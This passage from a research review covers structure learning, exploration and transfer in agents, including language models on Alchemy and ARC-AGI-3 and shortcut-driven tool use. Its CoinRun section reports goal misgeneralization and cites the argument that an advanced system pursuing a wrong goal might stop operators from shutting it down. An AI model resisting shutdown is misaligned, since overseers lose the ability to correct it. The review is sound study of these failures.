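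The researchers also proved that when results involve chance and depend on the current state as well as the action, no reward calculated from a finite number of such forecasts can always equal the information gained. Their version of Alchemy avoids this problem because the agent chooses a new stone for every test. In the real game, the agent has only three stones, and each potion changes what it can test next. But the potions there have no random effects, so even simple surprise should be a reasonable guide to which potion to test.

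This design avoids the trap by rewarding a test whether or not the agent can use the result. But it doesn't address V-MPO's problem, since V-MPO already had plenty of evidence. The experiments also don't show whether curiosity would raise an Alchemy score, because the agent never has to use its knowledge to improve stones.

*Fast Task Adaptation in Meta Reinforcement Learning via Latent Hypothesis-Planned Exploration* (Jacobson, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also changes how an agent explores, but its agent must also use what it finds. The game is a simplified version of Alchemy that describes each stone in words, such as "a bar of gold". During training, the agent learns a separate model of each chemistry. In a new game, it plans a short series of actions for which the models make very different predictions, then adopts the model that best fits the results.

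In one example, the shortest route to a diamond starts with the red potion in both possible chemistries. But red reveals little about which chemistry applies, so the agent does better to start with blue, which produces gold in one and iron in the other. Planned tests like this identified the closest model in 65–75% of trials, compared with 18–28% for random actions, and the agent solved the game up to four times as often in the time allowed.

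Both strategies chose from the same set of learned models, so the improvement comes from better exploration rather than a different training signal. The method also reduces the need to learn structure, because the agent is told during training which chemistry it is in and learns each one separately. In a new game, it has to recognise a similar chemistry but doesn't need to learn what all chemistries have in common.

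## Language-model agents in Alchemy and in tool use

Every network described so far learned Alchemy by training on it. Language models instead start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Sawyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested four of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, on a text version of the game without training them on it. All four models are now several generations old, but the experiments separate abilities that results for newer models often combine in a single score.

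### Alchemy as text

At each step, the model reads a numbered list of stones and potions. A typical entry describes a small, purple, pointy stone with a reward of −1. The model then chooses a stone and a potion by number, puts a stone in the cauldron, or ends the trial. As in the symbolic game, the colours in the numbered slots change from trial to trial. This may have caused much of V-MPO's difficulty, but it should be only a small problem for a language model, which has read many numbered lists.

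Even the basic prompt, which gives the least help, includes the aim of the game, the fact that potions change the stones' size, shape and colour, and a warning that there may be other rules. V-MPO had to learn all of this from reward, so the language models started with more information about the task.

Sawyer and colleagues used Alchemy's random heuristic as the lower reference point and divided every trial score by the oracle's:

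normalised score = agent's trial score / oracle's score with the same stones and potions

A score on this scale differs from the share of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer that an agent has closed. In Wang and colleagues' published scores, the heuristic averages about 0.51 of the oracle's score, and an agent that averages 0.8 has closed about 61% of the gap.

The researchers kept three measures apart:

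- **Performance:** the average normalised score over the ten trials of an episode.
- **Improvement:** the average of the last five trials minus the score of the first.
- **Adaptation:** the average over ten further trials after the chemistry has changed without warning.

Even an ideal reasoner would improve only slightly after the first trial. The ideal observer, which has to discover the chemistry, scored about 4 points less than the oracle over a whole episode. If it lost all 4 points in the first trial, where the oracle averages about 29, its normalised score would rise from roughly 0.86 in that trial to 1 in later ones, an improvement of 0.14. An agent that improves much more than this did badly in the first trial.

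Each condition also had only ten episodes, and therefore only ten first trials. If the improvement had a standard deviation of 0.3 across episodes, for example, its average would have to exceed about 0.21 to be statistically significant. Such a test could miss even an improvement as large as the ideal observer's.

### Principles and summaries

The researchers varied two kinds of help. In some conditions, the prompt also included general principles of Alchemy that don't reveal the current chemistry: the highest and lowest stone values, the three pairs of opposite potions, and the fact that the same potion always has the same effect on the same kind of stone.

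In some conditions, the model also wrote a summary after each trial, based on that trial and its previous summary. During the next trial, its context included only the latest summary and the events of the current trial. Without summaries, the context included everything that had happened in the episode.

| Help | Average score | Significant improvement over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini and o4-mini beat the heuristic | No model |
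| Principles | Much higher for Claude, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, slightly higher for Gemini | Gemini and Claude |
| Summaries | Higher for all four, but by less than with principles | Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT-4o |
| Both | About the same as with principles alone, slightly higher for ChatGPT-4o | Similar to either kind of help alone |

With no help, Gemini learned enough during the first trial to play well and then made no further progress, while the other models scored low from the start and did not improve. Gemini's consistently high scores are compatible with it having inferred the chemistry quickly, so its lack of improvement is weak evidence that it failed to do so.

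A summary gives the model no new evidence, since it only replaces the full record with a shorter one that the model wrote itself. The models that improved only with summaries had therefore failed to use information already in the full record. V-MPO had the same difficulty. However, the significance tests compared each model's improvement with zero and did not compare the conditions with each other. With ten episodes each, some of the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

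An experiment with a simpler game, Feature World, also supports the idea that the difficulty lies in using evidence. In this game, one colour or shape earns a reward, and the model must find it by picking up objects. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 found a rewarding object about as often as a player who always makes the most informative choice, even with many colours to test. When the reward depended on a combination of two features, most models did much worse as the number of colours grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the best possible result.

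In one published example, Gemini corrected its summaries over successive trials. Its first summary listed four kinds of stone as worth +1, including the kind that was actually worth +15 and the kind worth −3. By the fifth trial, it had correctly identified large, blue, pointy stones as the best, and noted that a green potion adds 14 points to a pointy stone but only 2 to a round one.

The fifth summary still contained the false rule that pink potions do nothing. In the first trial, turquoise had made a small, purple, pointy stone large. Pink reverses turquoise, so it must make that stone small again. A player who knew which colours reverse each other would not have written that pink has no effect. In this episode, at least, Gemini seems to have learned each colour's effect separately.

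With summaries, Gemini cut its potion use over the episode far more than the other models did, although its already high score rose only a little. When Claude had the principles, it scored well on average but made the elementary mistake of putting a stone with a negative value into the cauldron in 20–25% of trials. The random heuristic never does this, and the researchers could not explain why Claude did.

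### A chemistry that changes without warning

To test adaptation, Sawyer and colleagues joined two episodes into one sequence of 20 trials and changed the chemistry after the tenth without telling the models. The models wrote summaries and were given the stone values and potion pairs, but the prompt left out the statement that a potion's effects never change, which would have been false here.

This is a good performance probe because the random heuristic scores the same before and after the change. An agent that relies on the old chemistry should do worse at first and can recover only by learning the new one.

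The scores of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 fell after the chemistry changed and then returned to their earlier level. After the change, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o did no better than the heuristic. ChatGPT-4o had played well and improved before the change, so an agent can infer one chemistry from scratch and still fail to replace it with another.

Without summaries or stated principles, even Gemini's and Claude's scores fell sharply after the rules changed. Their context still contained ten trials of evidence for the old rules. Summaries may have helped because they let the model replace that evidence, but the experiment varied summaries and principles together, so it can't separate their effects. Among three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adapted, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo stayed at the heuristic's level throughout. None of the three writes out its reasoning before answering, so adaptation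 doesn't require that ability.

### Where the structure came from

Sawyer and colleagues call improvement over an episode meta-learning. In the terms used here, it is latent-state inference, because all ten trials in an episode share one chemistry. The researchers cleared the model's history between episodes, so it could not learn structure by comparing chemistries. In the ordinary episodes, any general knowledge of chemistries had to come from the prompt, pretraining or regularities within a single episode.

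Memory of Alchemy itself is an unlikely source. The game has been public since 2021, so the training text could have included descriptions of it, but the researchers questioned the models and found no knowledge of the potion pairs or the extreme stone values. More general knowledge is a more likely source, because text about chemistry, cooking and games contains many cases in which things of the same colour behave alike, and many descriptions of experiments that change one thing at a time.

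Removing one principle at a time shows how much each model needed the principles to be stated. Gemini's performance dropped little whichever one was removed. Claude's did not drop when one was removed, but it dropped a great deal when all three were. Removing the potion pairs hurt o4-mini most, and ChatGPT-4o fell to the heuristic's level when any one of the three was removed. So the stronger models did not need much of the structure to be stated, while the weaker ones had neither learned it in pretraining nor worked it out during play.

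A small side experiment came closest to testing structure learning. The researchers added up to four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's opening trials to the prompt, each from a different chemistry. A learner could have used them to notice, for example, that red and green are always opposites. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained slightly from one example and no more from extra ones, while ChatGPT-4o seemed to get worse with one or two. Four opening trials are very little experience, so the result doesn't rule out that language models can learn Alchemy's structure from play. But it does mean that the good scores are evidence of inference within an episode, which relies largely on knowledge from elsewhere.

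### Newer games with undisclosed rules

No one appears to have published Alchemy scores for the leading models of late 2026, but these models have played other games whose rules they had to discover. AutumnBench is a demanding test because it separates learning from scoring. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) that a memorised policy can earn a high reward, so they let the player explore a small grid world with no reward. The player then has to fill in hidden parts of a final image, report when the world's rules changed, or plan a route to a target arrangement.

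The benchmark has 43 worlds and 129 tasks. The 517 human participants did substantially better than the five leading models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explore and revise their beliefs. Those models came out before most of the progress described below.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on coloured grids, launched in March 2026. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player never receives instructions or learns the objective. It has up to seven actions and has to find out what they do. Each level's score depends on how many actions the player needs:

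level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the agent used)²

Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. An agent gets zero for a level it doesn't finish, and 1% for a level if it needs ten times as many actions as the baseline. Trial and error therefore scores almost nothing, whereas in Alchemy it gets half the ideal observer's score. This makes a high score in these games much stronger evidence that the agent worked out the rules.

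In the spring of 2026, the best models scored close to zero. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By the autumn, several models had nearly perfect scores. The table shows some of the results ARC Prize had listed by November 20. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule behind worked examples.

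| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

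A model can be good at inferring a rule from examples and still fail when it has to gather the evidence itself. Inkling 2 Small scored two points below Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which provides examples, but 70 points below it on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games the model must explore. The games also require long memory and planning, so exploration doesn't explain the whole gap.

People no longer have an advantage on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, the strongest version of GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics.

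### What the agent keeps from earlier moves

Much of the recent gain depends on the harness, the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI's engineers examined its play and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step.

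OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output, when engineers kept the model's reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize found a similar effect for GPT-6 Astra on games that aren't public. Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting with its notes as its only memory, and 96.7% even at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved and old material condensed.

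This is much like the effect of summaries in Alchemy, though the cause is partly different. The Alchemy models could see the whole episode and failed to use it, while GPT-5.6 had lost part of its record. In both cases, the score understated what the model could infer, so the low scores in the table may partly reflect the harness. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also used its provider's own memory settings when it got its perfect score.

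The visual format is another possible obstacle, as it was in 3D Alchemy. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, includes a side experiment with five ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, cleared every level of all five. The rewritten games could not match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial, so the conversion to text may also have made them easier to solve.

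### Rules that someone can check

Good play is still indirect evidence of what an agent has inferred, but some agents now write down their rules in a form that researchers can test. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, positions and the effects of controls in its own compact notation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings but calls their robustness "THE key question".

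*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to write its rules as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs the program against every move so far and reports any mismatch. The agent can also search for a plan inside the program without using real moves. When the agent carries out a plan, the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction.

Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Schema and 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness. The researchers removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which mattered, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

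| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from ignoring wrong predictions. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations that work only once. Without the automatic stop, it made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, the version without the stop made 58% of its moves after a prediction had already failed. The Alchemy models that never recovered from the change of chemistry may have had a similar weakness, but nobody has tested them with such a stop.

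A separate test without planning shows that knowing the rules isn't enough to act efficiently. In one level, the agent's program correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but the agent needed 233 actions when it worked out the route itself, compared with 65 when it used the search. Pinon and colleagues had seen the same benefit from tree search in Alchemy.

A program that fits all past moves may still be wrong about new ones. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tests this with an agent that also writes explicit rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers froze the final rules and applied them to new play, where they accepted every valid move. An earlier version, from before the agent had simplified its concepts, accepted only 67–70% of valid moves on screens that had not come up before. The researchers then altered one game so that each click changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, and the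 final rules rejected these moves. Rules that accepted everything would have failed this second test, so the two results together are good evidence that the agent had captured how the game works.

Hidden rules in text are a little harder for current models than these scores suggest. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At a medium setting, it won 11 games and lost 96 lives in the basic harness, and won 19 games and lost 34 lives with Schema. The games punish wrong guesses, so the drop in lost lives suggests that the model tested its rules better rather than making more attempts.

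### When a prompt triggers the wrong tool

These games reward an agent for getting the rules right, but in much practical work an agent can act for the wrong reason without penalty. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that could search the web or run Python code while it answered a question. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer, but did not supervise its choice of tool.

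The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. In each experiment, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. The cue was a line that looked like a web-index reference, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the answer between answer tags. They then gave the trained agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched, so any difference came from the cue.

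| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, with / without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The agent was trained on problems from DeepMath and tested on GSM8K, a separate set of easier problems. It had learned to use the cue as a shortcut, but this often didn't show in its final answers. When the cue was the web-index line, the agent searched about 40 times as often as it did without the cue, yet its accuracy on GSM8K was similar, at 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it. When the cue was the answer tags, accuracy fell by nearly 12 points.

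The answer tags worked as a cue only when they were strongly associated with search questions in training. When 80% of the training examples with the tags were search questions, the tags still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect disappeared. Yang and colleagues describe this as a threshold and leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training.

Cues related to programming, such as the header of a code notebook, had little effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics problems instead, and the agent didn't start running code on factual questions. During training, its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics had hardly changed. The researchers concluded that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well.

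They also swapped the cues. Programming cues on factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on mathematics problems did not lead to needless code. So the cue's meaning mattered as well as the agent's skill. The model probably associated web indexes with searching before this training began. If so, the same kind of general knowledge from pretraining that seems to have helped language models in Alchemy made it easier here to learn the wrong reason for searching.

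The evidence for the link with skill is weak because the study compares only two tools, which differ in many other ways. It also used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and ran each condition once, for 30 training steps.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted half a point for each one that wasn't:

total reward = 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0, − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

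The extra searches on mathematics problems almost vanished, and accuracy held up. The judge receives the question and draws on background knowledge that mathematics rarely needs a web search. The method therefore gives the agents information they lacked, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave V-MPO the chemistry. The published results for these agents cover only mathematics, where never searching is the right policy, so they don't show whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

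## What structure learning changes for transfer to new tasks

Transfer is an agent's performance on tasks it did not train on. It depends on both what the agent learned and how the new task differs from the training tasks. An agent that relies on a heuristic instead of the task's hidden structure can perform just as well until the task changes.

### Three ways a task can be new

A new task can differ from the training tasks in three ways:

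- It can be a new draw from the same family, such as an Alchemy chemistry that the agent has never met. Everything that all chemistries have in common still holds.
- Its surface can change, for example if the potions come in six new colours but work as before.
- Its causal rules can change, for example if red potions no longer reverse green ones.

| What the agent learned | New draw | New surface | New rules |
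|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-blind heuristic | Same modest score | Same score, unless the heuristic used the changed feature | Same score, if the habit still pays |
| Shortcut | High score while the cue holds | Low score if the cue disappears | Low score if the cue no longer goes with the right action |
| Structural model | High score after a few observations | High score if the agent still recognises the objects | Lower score until the agent revises the model |

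The Atari agents that lost points on simplified versions of their own games often fit the middle row. But steady transfer is not a reliable sign of structure learning. Alchemy's random heuristic ignores the colours, so it would still average 145.7 points if the designers broke the potion pairs but still gave each of the six moves its own colour.

The same change would also hurt an agent that relies on the pairs. Suppose the last stone is small, blue and pointy, and would be worth +15 if it became large. One red, one yellow and one turquoise potion remain. A player who has seen orange make a large stone small chooses yellow, because the two are usually opposites. But if red and yellow have swapped effects, yellow turns the stone purple, and its value drops to −1. Here, a player who knows nothing about the pairs and picks one of the three potions at random does better, getting 5 points on average.

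How long the damage lasts depends on the agent's prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a chemistry with a prior of zero stays at zero. The ideal observer considers only chemistries with the usual pairs, and the yellow potion's effect would rule out every one of them. An agent that gave unusual pairings even 1% of its prior would cope much better, because potions have no random effects and this one result would leave only the unusual pairings. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner with similar flexibility, which maintains a joint belief about the current state and about which version of the environment it is in.

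Knowledge of structure can also speed up recovery after a task changes. If only two colours have swapped, an agent that stores each colour's effect separately has to relearn those two effects and can keep the other four. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, studied this idea with one cause and one effect. A model with the correct causal direction adapted much faster when the change affected the cause.

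An agent can therefore lose more points than a heuristic after a rule change and still score higher. One that fell from 284 to 200 points would still be 54 points ahead of the random heuristic, which loses nothing. The meaning of a drop also depends on which rules changed. In the language-model experiments, the chemistry changed without warning but the potion pairs stayed the same, so the models faced a new draw from the same kind of game.

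### Low regret under many changes

Some transfer is impossible without knowledge of the causal rules. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the amount it loses by not following the best policy. If U is the utility (the quantity the agent should maximise), π the agent's policy and π* the best one, the regret is:

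δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]

A distributional shift is a change from training in how often different situations occur. Richens and Everitt treat shifts as interventions on a causal graph. They use local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value. A local intervention can fix a variable at a constant, add 2 to it, or swap its yes and no values. An experimenter can also mix interventions by applying each with some probability.

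If an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its policies are enough to work out the causal graph of all the variables that influence its utility, along with the graph's probabilities. This holds for almost all decision tasks that meet two assumptions: the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility, and no single policy is best for every distribution of those variables. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the utility fluctuates but never its average.

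The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. For example, an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. It gains 1 point for carrying one in the rain, loses 1 for carrying one on a dry day, and gets 0 for leaving it at home. When the sky is cloudy, it rains with probability 0.8, but the experimenter doesn't know this number. The experimenter tells the agent that he will make the sky cloudy with probability q and otherwise make the day dry. The chance of rain is then 0.8q, and carrying the umbrella has a positive expected score when this exceeds 0.5. As q rises, the agent starts to carry the umbrella at 0.625. The experimenter can then calculate the probability of rain under a cloudy sky as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

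The same method shows what causes what. If the experimenter forces the sky to be clear and mixes this with forced rain, the agent switches at a point that implies a much lower chance of rain, so the clouds must affect the rain. A low barometer reading also goes with rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain. An agent with no regret will ignore a forced needle, so its switching points will be the same wherever the needle is set. An agent that had learned only the correlation would carry an umbrella whenever the needle was forced down, even on dry days.

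The full proof applies this idea repeatedly. It starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back to their causes, according to a summary of *Robust agents learn causal world models* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Richens and Everitt also cover agents that are only nearly optimal. In the umbrella example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, because a mistake in that range loses little reward. The experimenter's estimate of the 0.8 could then be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. In general, errors in the estimates grow in proportion to the regret while it is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to find good policies after an intervention.

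If cloud cover, barometer readings and rain always vary together in the training data, the data may not show which causes which. The theorem implies that no learning algorithm can then guarantee low regret after an intervention on one of them without further assumptions or other data.

The original theorem does not apply to Alchemy or most other reinforcement-learning tasks, because the agent's actions change the environment (in Alchemy, the stones). *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and shows how to apply the result to sequential tasks with hidden state.

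The agent in the theorem also receives a description of each intervention, somewhat like the copy of V-MPO that received the chemistry. This makes its task easier than having to discover the change. But the result also applies to agents that have to discover the change, because an agent that can adapt without the description could ignore it.

### Success at many goals

An agent may also have to pursue new goals while the rules stay the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that can do this over many steps must have learned to predict its environment. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate on every goal of depth n or less, where δ is now a failure rate.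 The proof requires a finite, fully visible environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches actions. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can take action A and then have the button work at most r times in ten presses, or take action B and then have the button work more than r times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so when r is 6, the best agent begins with B. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so when r is 7, it begins with A. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the button typically works about seven times in ten, although the agent never states a probability.

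Let P be the true probability of a transition. The error of the estimate recovered from the agent's choices then satisfies:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has probability P = 0.5 and the agent is optimal on goals up to depth 51, the model's error is at most 0.1. An agent with half the best possible success rate has the same error bound if the goals go up to depth 101. An agent that reaches this rate on long goals therefore needs an accurate model, even though it often fails. Rare transitions are an exception because the error can be large relative to their probabilities.

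An agent doesn't need such a model for one-step goals, because it only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, not how likely that action is to succeed. Similarly, the two agents in the two-armed task agreed on which arm was better but disagreed about its value.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions because each failed completely on some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models on average, and the accuracy improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging because real agents are rarely competent at everything, but the environment was tiny.

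An agent needs more knowledge to transfer to new rules than to new goals. To pursue new goals under the old rules, it only has to predict what follows each action. If a barometer and the rain always change at the same moment, the agent can make these predictions without knowing which causes the other. Once someone interferes with the barometer, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the rain will change too.

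*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that they have a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose A and B equally often would achieve at least half the best success rate on such a goal, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also showed that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent has to master a much narrower range of goals.

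The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Because taking a long time carries no penalty, the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first choice. As Cifuentes points out, a time penalty might make the result false, and an agent whose goals referred only to what it observes might not need to know the hidden states.

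### What an agent has to remember

The theorem closest to Alchemy's case concerns memory. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that faces one of several hidden rule sets without knowing which. Suppose two rule sets call for different actions in the same visible state. If the agent's memory were the same under both, it would act the same way and go wrong in at least one. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under both rule sets, its memory in that state must therefore differ between the two.

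Yamin and colleagues also calculated how different the memories have to be. If the agent always reaches the state in question and rewards lose little value with delay, their result simplifies to:

separation ≥ 1 − 2 × (agent's loss / cost of a wrong action)

Separation is 0 if the agent's memories have the same distribution under both rule sets and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. If a wrong action costs 1 point, an agent that loses at most 0.1 points under each rule set must have a separation of at least 0.8. If the agent loses 0.5 points under each, the formula doesn't guarantee any separation.

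The researchers illustrated the theorem with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but in some episodes the effects of the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes. Three agents with different kinds of memory succeeded in 75–88%, and an agent that was told whether the actions were swapped always succeeded.

After training the agents, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier could not distinguish the two mappings, because the corridor gives no evidence about them. After the agents with memory had tried one arm and come back, the classifier identified the mapping with 97–100% accuracy. For the agent without memory, accuracy stayed at chance.

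A recurrent agent that received the mapping as an input succeeded in 78% of episodes, about the same as the two that had to infer it. Failure to infer the mapping therefore probably doesn't explain why those two fell short of 100%.

The agent needs very little structure to pass this test, because it only has to remember one of two mappings, both of which it met many times in training. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that if an agent's memory is enough to predict how well the agent would do on a wide range of one-step goals, it is also enough to approximately reconstruct the effects of the agent's actions. In the fork experiment, a network that read a recurrent agent's memory predicted the next position wrongly 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

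### Why a structure-blind agent can escape the theorems

Under all these theorems, a competent agent must know the task's structure, so an agent that doesn't know it must do badly on some intervention, goal or rule set that the theorem covers. In Alchemy, the random heuristic does badly and V-MPO does not score much better, so the theorems do not imply that V-MPO knew the chemistry.

An agent can also be wrong about the rules without losing reward if it faces only a narrow range of tasks. In the two-armed task, the agent that believes the arms are unrelated earns as much as the agent that knows they are opposed, whichever arm is good. Adding the sure payment of 0.6 widens the range, and the agent with the wrong belief then earns less. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. No experimenter could test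 a real agent that thoroughly, but an agent that is robust to fewer changes may still have learned part of the causal graph.

The memory theorem also has a demanding condition, because it compares the agent with the best policy for each rule set, including policies given the rules from the start. This standard is reasonable in Alchemy, where the ideal observer scores only about 4 points less than the oracle. No agent could meet it in a game where an agent loses many points while finding out the rules.

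Even where a theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to choose its actions. The summary of *Robust agents learn causal world models* objects to the term "world model" because the proof shows that an outsider can reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's behaviour, whereas a world model would be something inside the agent that the agent consults. The summary compares the proof to an economics theorem that derives a utility function from a person's bets without implying that the person calculates one. Richens and colleagues accept the same limit for their own theorem. To find out whether a network uses a model, researchers have to intervene inside it, as they did with the Sokoban agent.

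### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In the theorems, the utility function or the goal is given. An agent that learns from reward also has to learn what to pursue, and it can carry its skills over to a new task without carrying over the intended goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun, a platform game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The game generates a different level each time, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

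The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skills transferred because jumping and dodging work the same way wherever the coin is. Going right was a shortcut that had earned full reward in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as though it were pursuing a different reward.

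They found the same pattern in other games:

- Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time.
- Agents trained to open chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, went out of their way to collect all the keys when there were twice as many keys as chests. Only the chests earned reward.

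The word "goal" might suggest more than the experiments show. An agent that tends to move right would behave much like one that represents the end of the level as a target. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, as expected if it just tends to move right. But another part of the same network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall and was unaffected by the coin. The two parts had learned different shortcuts, so it would be misleading to say that the network had one clear but mistaken goal.

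This matters for safety because the reward was correct: the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. Tests on new levels of the usual kind would have shown nothing wrong. Langosco and colleagues argue that such a failure could be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. They suggest that, in the extreme case, an advanced system might stop its operators from shutting it down. CoinRun shows that a correct reward and good test results are not enough to rule out the underlying problem, though it is not evidence that the extreme case will happen.

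Better knowledge of the causal rules would not necessarily help. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun's physics could still run past the coin, and would be even better at reaching the end of the level.

### Which kinds of variety remove a shortcut

The CoinRun agents trained on many different levels, but the coin's position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere else. The maze agents needed more variation, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared in quite a large area around it.

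*CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about reward there. The agent went for the coin.

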